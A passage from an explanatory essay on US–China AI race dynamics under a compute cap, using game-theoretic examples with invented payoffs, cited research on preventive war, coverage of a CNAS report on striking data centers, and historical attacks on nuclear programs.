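People only partly follow the formula. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight laboratory experiments in which 970 people played 18 versions of the stag hunt. Participants cooperated more often when cooperating required less confidence in the other player, and this pattern grew stronger as they gained experience. In the two versions where q\* was below 50 percent, most people were cooperating by the eighth round.

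When q\* was between 50 and 90 percent, the share who cooperated by the eighth round ranged from none in some versions to 90 percent in others. Some of this variation seems to reflect how often the same two people could expect to meet, since those with more expected meetings cooperated more.

The players in these experiments were not governments and were not risking a war. Still, the results are a reason to treat 89 percent as a measure of the pressure to race, not as a forecast. Two governments with a long record of keeping agreements might hold back where strangers would race. But a government deciding whether to trust its rival would have to allow for the rival being as unpredictable as the players were.

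### When the pressure is weaker

The short-breakout case assumes that a brief lead is worth almost as much as keeping the cap and that the other side suffers badly. Changing those assumptions can greatly change the answer. The numbers below are again invented, and R stays at 10.

| Variation on the short-breakout case | T | P | S | q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 9 | 3 | −5 | 89% |
| The lead is worth less | 7 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
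| Each side can start within days of the other | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| Racing risks losing control of the AI | 7 | 0 | −7 | 70% |

A lead would be worth less if the country in second place could copy the new system, buy access to it or build its own soon afterwards. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if AI abilities jumped very quickly. With gradual progress, other countries could keep up or interfere, so the loser would be worse off but not at the winner's mercy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in a formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

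A fast response helps even more. If China can follow within days, the Americans gain almost nothing by racing first, as in the earlier example of equal rebuilding times. This requires that China detect the American move quickly and that a lead of a few days be too short to decide the outcome.

A government that responds quickly may also respond to a breakout that did not happen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze a version of the game in which one side chooses first and the other replies to what it thinks it saw. Suppose Washington chooses first, with the original short-breakout values. If Beijing will answer racing with racing, Washington gets only 3 from breaking out instead of 9, so it needs just 53 percent confidence to hold. But if Beijing mistakes American restraint for a breakout one time in ten and races in response, the figure rises to 59 percent. At four mistakes in ten, it returns to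 89 percent, which eliminates the benefit of a quick reply.

The danger of losing control of a powerful AI usually favors holding, because an uncontrolled system could harm its builder as well as everyone else. In the table, this danger takes 2 points from each country if one races and 3 points if both do. This lowers the confidence a country needs in order to hold, but only to 70 percent.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why the danger of losing control of a superintelligence may not deter a government from building one. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it goes ahead, because building carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and holding back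 carries a 20 percent chance. To hold back, it would need to be 90 percent sure that China would do the same.

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments should also weigh the dangers of racing. A race could start a war, they say, and whoever controlled the winning system could overthrow democracy at home. They add that the sudden jump in ability needed for a decisive advantage would also make the system hardest to control. Given these dangers, they expect both countries to prefer mutual restraint.

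When the risk of losing control is very high, a government might prefer falling behind to joining a race that would probably end in catastrophe. In that case S is higher than P, the government holds whatever its rival does, and its threat to respond loses force. In Gan's scenario with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe from a race, the leader would not restart even if it caught the other side cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Before then, a rival that thought the danger was exaggerated could break out without expecting a response. Two governments with very different views of AI risk may therefore be in a more fragile position than two that are equally worried.

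### When no amount of trust is enough

The analysis so far assumes that both governments want the cap to hold. If T is higher than R, a government prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In the short-breakout case, raising T from 9 to 11 raises q\*, the confidence a government needs in its rival's restraint before it will hold back, to 114 percent. Confidence can't exceed 100 percent, so the government races even if it fully trusts its rival.

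Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, expect countries to speed up when the perceived benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. A crisis could temporarily make the benefits seem greater than the risks. A government that normally values a stable cap more than a lead may prefer the lead if it thinks it is about to lose Taiwan.

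Inspectors who confirm that China's chips are idle can keep a frightened American government from racing. The same report would show an ambitious government that it had a chance to take the lead. That government would hold back only if breaking out carried a penalty, or if China could respond fast enough to make the lead worthless. Neither country can easily tell whether the other is frightened or ambitious, and in a crisis a government's own leaders may disagree about their motives.

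### If one side can break out faster

The two countries' breakout times need not match. Suppose the United States has far more chips and could break out in three months, while China would need a year. Their payoffs might then look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | R | T | P | S | q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster country | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Slower country | 10 | 4 | −3 | −5 | 25% |

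The faster country is more likely to abandon the cap. It expects to do well in a race, so it loses little by starting one. But it could also wait for proof, since it can overtake a rival that starts first. If its advantage were large enough to raise S from 4 to 5.5, it would need only 33 percent confidence. A big lead in chips can therefore reassure a government whose main motive is fear, but it does not restrain one that wants to use the lead.

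The slower country will hold even if it has little confidence that its rival will, because racing would barely help it. If the United States breaks out, China gets −5 by holding and −3 by joining in. Since both outcomes are bad, the slower country may look for options outside the game, such as attacking its rival's data centers or secretly starting to race long before any crisis. The faster country can foresee this and may come to distrust its rival even when that rival is holding.

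Gan's results suggest that near equality is also dangerous. The follower that needed 12 months to catch the paused leader would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power. If the two are already equal in ability, whichever cheats takes the lead immediately. Equal rebuilding times can still deter both sides if a small lead is useless. But Gan assumes that overtaking the rival is decisive in itself, and under that assumption equality leaves no time to respond.

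### Insurance that looks like a breakout

A government that worries about its rival can prepare without breaking the cap. It can reserve chips that usually serve customers, keep a training team on call, test its software and arrange extra electricity. If the rival then breaks out, the government can follow sooner, which makes holding safer from its own point of view. In the short-breakout case, preparations that raised S from −5 to 0 would lower the confidence it needs from 89 to 75 percent.

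When a government prepares to respond quickly to a rival's breakout, it makes waiting riskier for the rival. The chips and engineers that would speed up its response would also speed up a breakout of its own, so the rival has less warning. The rival therefore needs more confidence that the government won't race, but it has less than before, because a government planning to race would take the same steps.

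The size of this second effect follows from a standard rule for updating probabilities, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply to misread actions. Suppose Beijing starts out 90 percent sure that Washington will hold. It believes that a government planning to race would certainly reserve its chips, and that a peaceful one would do so 30 percent of the time as a precaution. Then it learns that Washington has reserved them:

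*chance that Washington is planning to race = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%*

Beijing's confidence has fallen to 73 percent. That is still far above the 33 percent it needs when the breakout time is long, but below the 89 percent it needs when the breakout time is short, so in the short case Beijing races. If Beijing reserves its own chips first, Washington makes the same calculation about Beijing. The cap could collapse this way without either government having planned to break it.

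Preparations are less alarming when peaceful governments always make them. If Beijing expected every American government to reserve chips in a crisis, it would learn nothing new from seeing one do so, and would remain 90 percent confident that the government was peaceful. The shorter warning time would still be a problem.

Rules for leaving an agreement can prompt the same preparations. If a cap has a fixed end date and developers are confident it will not be renewed, Finke expects them to spend the last months preparing to speed up. Many treaties also let a state withdraw after giving notice. Finke considers a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest completed buildout of a frontier data center. Most of the 86 international agreements compared in an earlier study require longer notice. A government that gave notice in a crisis would be warning the other side to start preparing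 at once, so one that wanted a head start would have a reason to skip the notice.

### Is this like mobilizing an army?

The spiral resembles the mutual alarm that Schelling saw in 1914. But unlike a partly mobilized army, which can already fight, a half-finished training run cannot destroy anything. If a run takes months, diplomats have that long to get it stopped, so a race that begins in the first week of a crisis could be stopped before the crisis ends. The government that started the run can also stop it without leaving its borders undefended.

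However, a short delay at the start may become a large gap later. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. If a rival follows the same path two months behind, without copying anything, then by Gan's equations it trails by about 3 percent of the whole distance when the leader is three months in, and by about 40 percent when the leader finishes.

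These figures rest on assumptions about self-improving AI that may prove wrong, and copying would narrow the gap. But a government that believed the figures would see little benefit in waiting two months for diplomacy, even though its rival's lead at that point would look trivial.

A country that stops a run also keeps what it gained. Demobilizing an army reduces the threat at the border, but a developer that stops training still has the improved model and knows which methods worked. Unless the two governments also agree on what happens to the new model, the country that has it will begin the next crisis with a shorter breakout time.

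## Why might a government strike before a rival breaks out?

A government that sees its rival's breakout time shrinking can try to destroy the rival's data centers while it is still the stronger side, instead of starting its own training run. It may have reason to attack even if the rival has kept every rule of the cap and has no plan to leave it. The attacker worries about how the rival will behave once it is stronger, and a promise made today does little to ease that worry.

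### A promise the stronger side would break

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one would later gain from breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large and rapid shifts in power create this problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it has that strength, it can demand a better deal. A declining state that expects this may prefer to fight before power shifts.

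Suppose that states A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each of them, and that a war would cost each side 15. A would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, but only a 20 percent chance after B had built a powerful AI system. (All these numbers are invented.)

If A fights now, it can expect 60 − 15, or 45. If A waits, B can expect 80 − 15, or 65, from a later war, so B will reject any settlement that gives it less than 65. That leaves A with at most 35, which is less than the 45 it can expect from fighting now, so A attacks.

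Both sides would do better with an even split than with a war today. The split would give each side 50, and B expects only 25 from the war. B would be willing to promise A half, but A has no reason to believe the promise, because B could get 65 by fighting once it had its new system.

The same reasoning gives a general test:

*A attacks if (fall in A's chance of winning × stake) > (A's war costs + B's war costs)*

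B's costs count because they determine how much B would concede later to avoid a war. In the example, a fall of 40 percentage points on a stake of 100 is worth 40, which exceeds the combined costs of 30, so A attacks.

If A's chance would fall only to 50 percent, its loss is 10, compared with the same 30. B could then expect 35 from a later war, so it might accept a deal that leaves A as much as 65. A needs only 45 to prefer peace, so peace is possible but not certain. If A expected B to concede as little as it could, A would expect to end up with 35 and would still attack.

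Under a compute cap, B might never break out. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B will, and that A could not stop it later, the expected fall is 20 points instead of 40. Preventing that fall is worth 20, less than the 30 A would lose by attacking, so A waits. At these values, A attacks only if it thinks a successful breakout is more than 75 percent likely.

### What nuclear retaliation does to the costs

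Those figures are for a limited war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on data centers could lead to a nuclear exchange, which would be far worse than losing the original dispute. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in such an exchange. A 1 percent chance of one adds 10 to each side's expected losses and raises the combined total from 30 to 50. A no longer attacks, because the fall in its chance of winning is worth only 40. Any chance of a nuclear exchange above half a percent would deter A.

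But A may have more than 100 at stake. Katzke and Futerman base their warning that a race could start a war on the assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. A government that believes this may think losing the race is about as bad as nuclear war. If A's stake is 1,000, the same fall is worth 400, and A would accept up to an 18.5 percent chance of a nuclear exchange.

In every row below, A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 percent.

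| Stake | Chance that a war turns nuclear | Fall × stake | Combined costs | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 40 | 30 | yes |
| 100 | 1% | 40 | 50 | no |
| 1,000 | 10% | 400 | 230 | yes |
| 1,000 | 25% | 400 | 530 | no |
| 1,000 | 25% now, none once B has its system | 400 | 280 | yes |

In the last row, B's new system would let it destroy or block A's nuclear weapons. A still risks a nuclear exchange by attacking now. But if A waited, B would have little to fear from a later war, so it would concede little to avoid one. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage a preventive attack much less if A expects the breakout to make A's own weapons useless.

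### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon doubts that AI could make it safe to strike a nuclear-armed rival first. He discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. As the editors summarize his argument, AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or provide a perfect defense against the weapons that survived. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test a solution under real conditions. The defender can also respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a bomb. So even a country with an enormous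 economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a rival with comparable nuclear forces. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

If he is right, the situation in the last row of the table will not arise. Nuclear retaliation would remain possible after a breakout, and a government that fell behind in AI would be poorer and weaker but not defenseless, so the stake would also be smaller.

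Other analysts fear that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon, on the other side of this dispute, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by assumption, beyond present understanding. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence altogether, but it gives no reason to think that a submarine would be easy to find. Fearon's case is strongest for systems that resemble today's, and neither side has evidence about systems far beyond them.

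But a government acts on what it believes, and it may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the collection that fear of a rival soon becoming capable of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, likewise warns that a government with this fear could feel it had to strike first. Fearon's argument can restrain a frightened government only if its leaders know and accept it.

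### What a short breakout time changes

Rivals can still bargain when power shifts slowly. Suppose government A's chance of winning a war against its rival B falls from 60 to 20 percent over four years, by 10 points a year. If the stakes are worth 100, each year of waiting lowers A's expected gain from war by 10, while avoiding war saves the two sides a combined 30. B could compensate A with a concession that is hard to reverse, such as scrapping some of its chips or giving way in a territorial dispute. If B delivers nothing in the first year, A can still fight with a 50 percent chance of winning, so A risks little by trying to bargain first.

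The yearly losses still add up to 40, so the bargains work only if B makes the concessions it promised. With a six-week breakout, the whole shift could be over before negotiators had agreed on what B should give up, let alone confirmed that B had given it up.

A short breakout time also forces A to decide while it is still unsure what B will do. With a negative warning margin, A has to act on its estimate of the chance that B will break out, or accept the risk. It will often accept the risk, since few governments could be 75 percent sure that a rival that has followed the rules is about to abandon them. In a serious crisis, A's estimate could rise quickly.

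The risk of a strike may be highest just before the breakout time becomes short. In Gan's scenario, the time the weaker country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 over the first year of a pause. If the leader needs nine months to detect and answer a breakout, it can calculate that it will lose its warning margin before that year ends. It might attack before then, even if it thought a breakout that year was unlikely, because afterward it would never have useful warning again.

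Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite about speed in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments know little about each other's abilities and can easily misjudge them. A faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would know more about each other's abilities. Brundage disagrees because haste encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

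Kreps is right that a slow shift gives governments more time to make mistakes as well as bargains. But her argument holds only if the race is open as well as fast, and competition tends to make countries more secretive. A country breaking out of a cap would probably move fast but keep the abilities that matter secret. If it expelled the inspectors, other governments would know it was breaking out, but they would lose their best source of information about how far it had got.

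AI might eventually ease the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could help countries monitor arms agreements or even make promises they could not break. If a rising state could bind itself this way, it would remove the reason to attack it. But the attack would come before anyone had built a system that could guarantee the promise.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) study this question most directly in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues, and ask whether governments would go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. Their framework sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and they draw on three scenarios of how pressure to attack could lead to fighting. They conclude that the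 probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country that already had AGI would be more likely to start a preventive war to protect its monopoly than a country without it would be to stop a rival from getting there first.

A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive military action more broadly. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary of the study, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who understand how much AI could change may prepare for it better but may also see more reason to attack.

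The earlier test suggests an explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem surprising because a government about to fall behind looks more desperate than one that is ahead. Suppose the owner of the only AGI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, which will drop to 50 percent when its rival catches up. For a government facing a rival's first AGI, the chance drops from 50 to 20 percent, also a 30-point drop. But if AGI also reduces its owner's losses in a war, so that the two sides' combined losses are 20 points instead of 30, the owner attacks and the other government does not. The owner has also seen what its system can do, while the other government has to act on a prediction.

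Promising to match any breakout might not be enough to keep a cap in place, because a country that broke out successfully would have a reason to attack its rival's data centers before the rival could follow. Schelling expected the same in an imagined disarmed world, where the first country to rebuild its nuclear weapons might bomb its enemies' workshops.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers who have no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same complacency that leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI may keep them from attacking each other over it. Destroying a rival's program might also be impossible. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

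A government might strike first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Such a war could start during a crisis over Taiwan.

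Both studies treat preventive war as unlikely in ordinary conditions, and in both the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe AI can do. Those beliefs could change quickly. A government that ignores self-improving AI while it is theoretical may react very differently when its intelligence agencies report that a rival's AI is designing its own successor.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. A treaty that capped training or required inspectors at every large data center would partly remove this obstacle, because a violation would give the attacker a clear point at which to act and a justification. That might make a threat of force clearer, but it might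 also make leaders feel obliged to carry out the threat over a violation that changed little.

### What Jacob Stokes recommended

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that a former White House official wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centers. They were describing *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published on August 27. Its author, Jacob Stokes, had worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

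The summary makes nine recommendations, none of which is a strike. The closest is to rehearse a crisis in which China nears AGI, so that officials can work out when and how the United States might step in. Stokes also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI, set up diplomatic channels with China, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes includes military attack among the options he discusses. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on what a "laggard state" might do about a rival's AGI. The state could sabotage the systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The final option is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous, with the greatest risk of escalation. The Chinese news site Guancha, drawing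 on reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, says the options also included preventive strikes before China had AGI (*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, 2026). According to Guancha, Stokes said at an online event on September 3 that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

So Stokes wanted the government to study an attack and prepare the evidence for a decision, but he did not urge it to attack. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), stayed fairly close to this distinction, but OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, did not. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* was the bluntest headline and attributed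 that instruction to Stokes.

Some of Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. The slower that process is, the smaller the sudden fall in the other country's chances. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, visible moment, in which case planners would struggle to tell whether an attack would still be preventive. Finally, he describes China's interest in AGI as mixed. Beijing is giving it higher priority, but Chinese developers do not treat it as their guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does.

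According to Guancha, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that a strike would risk war between two nuclear powers. He also called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over what somebody might or might not do with them later. The second objection applies to all preventive attacks, because they punish a possible future act.

TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers. Stokes cites an estimate that the United States leads in advanced models by some months, so for now China has more reason to fear a sudden shift in power. Rendall and colleagues criticize the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on similar grounds. His plan for the United States to reach superintelligence first and then negotiate from strength seems to assume that China would not attack in the meantime.

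Chinese commentators took the report seriously. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank does not make government policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisoned relations. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, compared the idea to terrorism. It stressed the think tank's ties to the US government, including a founder who later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and suggested that such ideas could one day become policy.

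The commentary also described the proposal as a "preemptive strike", whereas Guancha used the Chinese term for a preventive one. The difference matters because China could become the target of a preventive strike even if it were not planning an attack or a breakout. Newspaper commentaries are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders intend, but they show how easily one country's contingency planning can look like a threat to the other.

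### How fear of a strike can hasten a breakout

A government that expects an attack may try to finish its AI system first. Suppose B believes that A has a 2 percent chance of striking in any month that B keeps to the cap, and a 6 percent chance in any month that B is breaking out. B also believes that a finished system would protect it.

| B's choice | Chance of suffering a strike |
|---|---|
| Keep to the cap for two years | 38% |
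| Break out, needing 12 months | 52% |
| Break out, needing 4 months | 22% |

B is safer keeping to the cap if a breakout takes a year, but safer breaking out if it takes four months, even though each of those months is three times as dangerous. This is true even if B neither wants dominance nor expects A to break out.

A can do the same calculation. If A thinks B has become afraid of a strike, it should expect B to break out sooner, which gives A more reason to strike now. Schelling found a similar spiral when two warning systems could both raise false alarms, but here B responds to the danger by building the system A fears.

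The prospect of reaching superintelligence first also weakens threats meant to keep a rival from building it. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that such threats probably won't hold back AI progress, especially if one side thinks it can get there first. A state could also feel pressure to race without any explicit threat. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe one is under way.

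B's calculation depends on how much protection it expects from the finished system. Its first powerful model might need months more work before it could defend anything, and the data centers running it would be as easy to hit as before. If the system gave B no protection, and the monthly risk returned to 2 percent after a four-month breakout, the chance of a strike over the full two years would be 48 percent. B would then be safer keeping to the cap, even with the short breakout time.

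## Have governments acted on such pressures?

Governments have often seen a rival prepare for war or come close to getting a powerful new weapon, and they usually did not attack. Wars have very rarely begun because one side expected an imminent attack. Attacks on nuclear programs are more common, but nearly all the targets were countries without nuclear weapons. There is no comparable record for AI, so researchers have used exercises in which people play the part of governments.

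### How rare are preemptive wars?

In a 1995 article subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three such wars in the past century. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Betts uses "preemption" in the strict sense, for attacks on an enemy that is already preparing to attack.

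Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967 comes closest to the logic of a negative warning margin. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and an Arab offensive could have cut through Israel's narrow territory. Israel could match the Arab armies only by calling up its reserves, and its economy could not spare those workers for long, so it would have grown weaker while it waited for proof of an attack. Betts considers this the only one of the three attacks that was clearly right.

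In Korea, Chinese leaders feared that American troops would move against China once they reached the Yalu River on its border. Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. Gavin points out that most historians now stress the deliberate political decisions behind the First World War, so it may not belong on the list.

Betts attributes the short list to uncertainty. Soldiers may be gathering at a border because their government plans to attack or because it is frightened, and the other side can rarely tell which. Leaders in that position have usually waited, whereas the argument about negative warning margins predicts that they would act more hastily.

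But a short list of wars does not show how dangerous each crisis was. Three preemptive wars would be alarming if governments had faced only six crises in which striking first offered a large advantage, but reassuring if they had faced 300. Cold War governments also spent decades trying to remove the temptation to strike first, and they made such crises rarer by building forces that could survive a first strike, as Schelling recommended. A compute cap with very short breakout times could bring that temptation back.

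Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a different method and got a much larger number. He used databases covering the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. In these databases, a state is "revisionist" if it wanted to overturn the existing order. Lindley treated every other state as content with that order, and reasoned that a contented state attacking a revisionist one probably feels threatened.

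| Who attacked whom | Wars | Lindley's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contented state attacked revisionist state | 15 to 17 | Preemptive or preventive |
| Contented state attacked contented state | 2 | Probably preemptive or preventive |
| Revisionist state attacked revisionist state | 9 | Unclear |
| Revisionist state attacked contented state | 51 to 53 | Neither |

Between 19 and 33 percent of the wars were preemptive or preventive, depending on how many of the 11 unclear cases count. Lindley's best estimate is 29 percent, or 23 wars, which he reached by comparing military and economic strength. In the clearest cases, the attacker had about 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, while revisionist states that attacked contented ones had about 70 percent. The power balance in the unclear cases suggested that about eight of them were preemptive or preventive.

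Lindley's finding does not contradict Reiter's count of three preemptive wars, because Lindley's databases do not record how imminent a threat was, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. Betts agrees that preventive wars are common if one accepts the attackers' own reasons. Lindley's method also produces some odd results, such as counting the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the databases treat the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as revisionist. Lindley acknowledged the problem but kept the databases' labels to avoid choosing cases that suited him.

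One of Lindley's results fits poorly with the theory of preventive attack, in which a government strikes while it is still the stronger side. The attackers in his clearest cases were slightly weaker than their targets on average, and they won only 47 percent of their wars, compared with 66 percent for revisionist attackers in the same database. If his labels are roughly right, a government that fears the future may start a war it has a poor chance of winning. A large American lead in chips or weapons would then be a weaker guarantee of Chinese restraint than it appears.

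### What predicts an attack on a nuclear program?

A nuclear program is more like an AI breakout than an army at the border is, because the danger comes from what a rival is building. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It then tests statistically what set these cases apart.

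Governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they had fought the other country before, when the country with the program was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to hold governments back.

The result for earlier fighting was statistically strong, with an estimate nearly three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate. This confirms the calculation but not the judgments behind the data, such as when a government's interest in an attack counts as serious.

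In a later article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) wrote that a history of violent conflict is typically necessary for an attack on nuclear facilities. Most of the attacks they found took place during an ongoing war. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s. They counted only two peacetime attacks up to 2012, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel had fought several wars against Arab coalitions that included both countries.

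The United States and China meet all three conditions when China is the target. They fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is authoritarian. A Chinese attack on the United States would meet only the first two, because the United States is a democracy. If states attacked AI programs for the same reasons, these two would be among the rivals more likely to consider force.

Considering force is much more common than using it, though. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes a series of plans that governments drew up or discussed and then abandoned:

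| Target | Government considering an attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | It had plans to destroy the Dimona nuclear site but did not use them |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | It asked the United States for help and got no encouragement |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then India called it off at the last minute |
| India, 1984 | Pakistan | Officials considered strikes during a crisis |
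| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Washington was prepared to risk war, but a diplomatic deal ended the crisis |

The reasons governments have held back from attacking are hard to reconcile with the finding that retaliation and condemnation make little difference. Fuhrmann writes that American officials held back from bombing North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor, and Bush declined because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country.

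Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a deterrent that was decisive in a few cases may not produce a statistical pattern across many pairs of countries. A government that planned a raid and dropped it out of fear is also counted in the data as having seriously considered attacking. The test covered targets that had no nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether nuclear retaliation would deter an attack.

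How far the program has progressed also matters. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a bomb takes so long to build that rivals have both the time and a reason to settle their grievances by force before it is finished. Their comparison of nuclear programs and armed conflicts across countries supported this, and is the most direct statistical evidence for the commitment problem.

The two peacetime attacks, Israel's bombings of Iraq and Syria, came early. Fuhrmann notes that neither country was about to build a weapon, and each had one main facility whose loss would set its program back. A more advanced program usually has several sites, some of them hidden or well protected. As a program advances, other governments therefore tend to fear it more, while a single raid becomes less likely to stop it. A government that expected the same pattern in AI might strike years before a breakout was possible,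 when its evidence about the rival's intentions was weakest.

### Why the United States did not attack China

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that China would soon have nuclear weapons and would then behave more aggressively. He seriously considered using force to stop China from getting them, at a time when the United States already had thousands and China could not have retaliated with any. Fuhrmann describes options that included using small nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants.

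The United States still chose not to attack, and Fuhrmann cites the military drawbacks of an attack as one reason. American officials also disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that it would do little to change the real balance of power in Asia. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its facilities without provocation. China exploded its first bomb the following month.

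The warning was poor even though Washington had watched the program for years. The day before the explosion, the CIA expected a test within six to eight months (Reiter 2006, *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*). In July 1949, the CIA had predicted that the first Soviet bomb would not be ready until mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one weeks later. A government that planned to strike at the last safe moment would have missed it both times.

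Betts thinks events proved the restraint right. Within a few years President Nixon had opened relations with China, which became a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. Proposals in the early 1950s to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger looked outdated even sooner, because Stalin died in 1953. In both cases the danger that seemed to justify a war changed for reasons unrelated to the weapons.

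Someone who favored an attack could answer that China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, which limit what the United States can do in a crisis over Taiwan. American officials knew neither outcome in 1964. The case does show that a government with overwhelming military superiority, facing an authoritarian rival it had recently fought, decided it could tolerate that rival having a new weapon. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, American officials did not expect their own power to fall enough to justify an attack. The case is less reassuring for AI if leaders believe that the first advanced system would leave them helpless.

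### Osirak and the dispute over its effects

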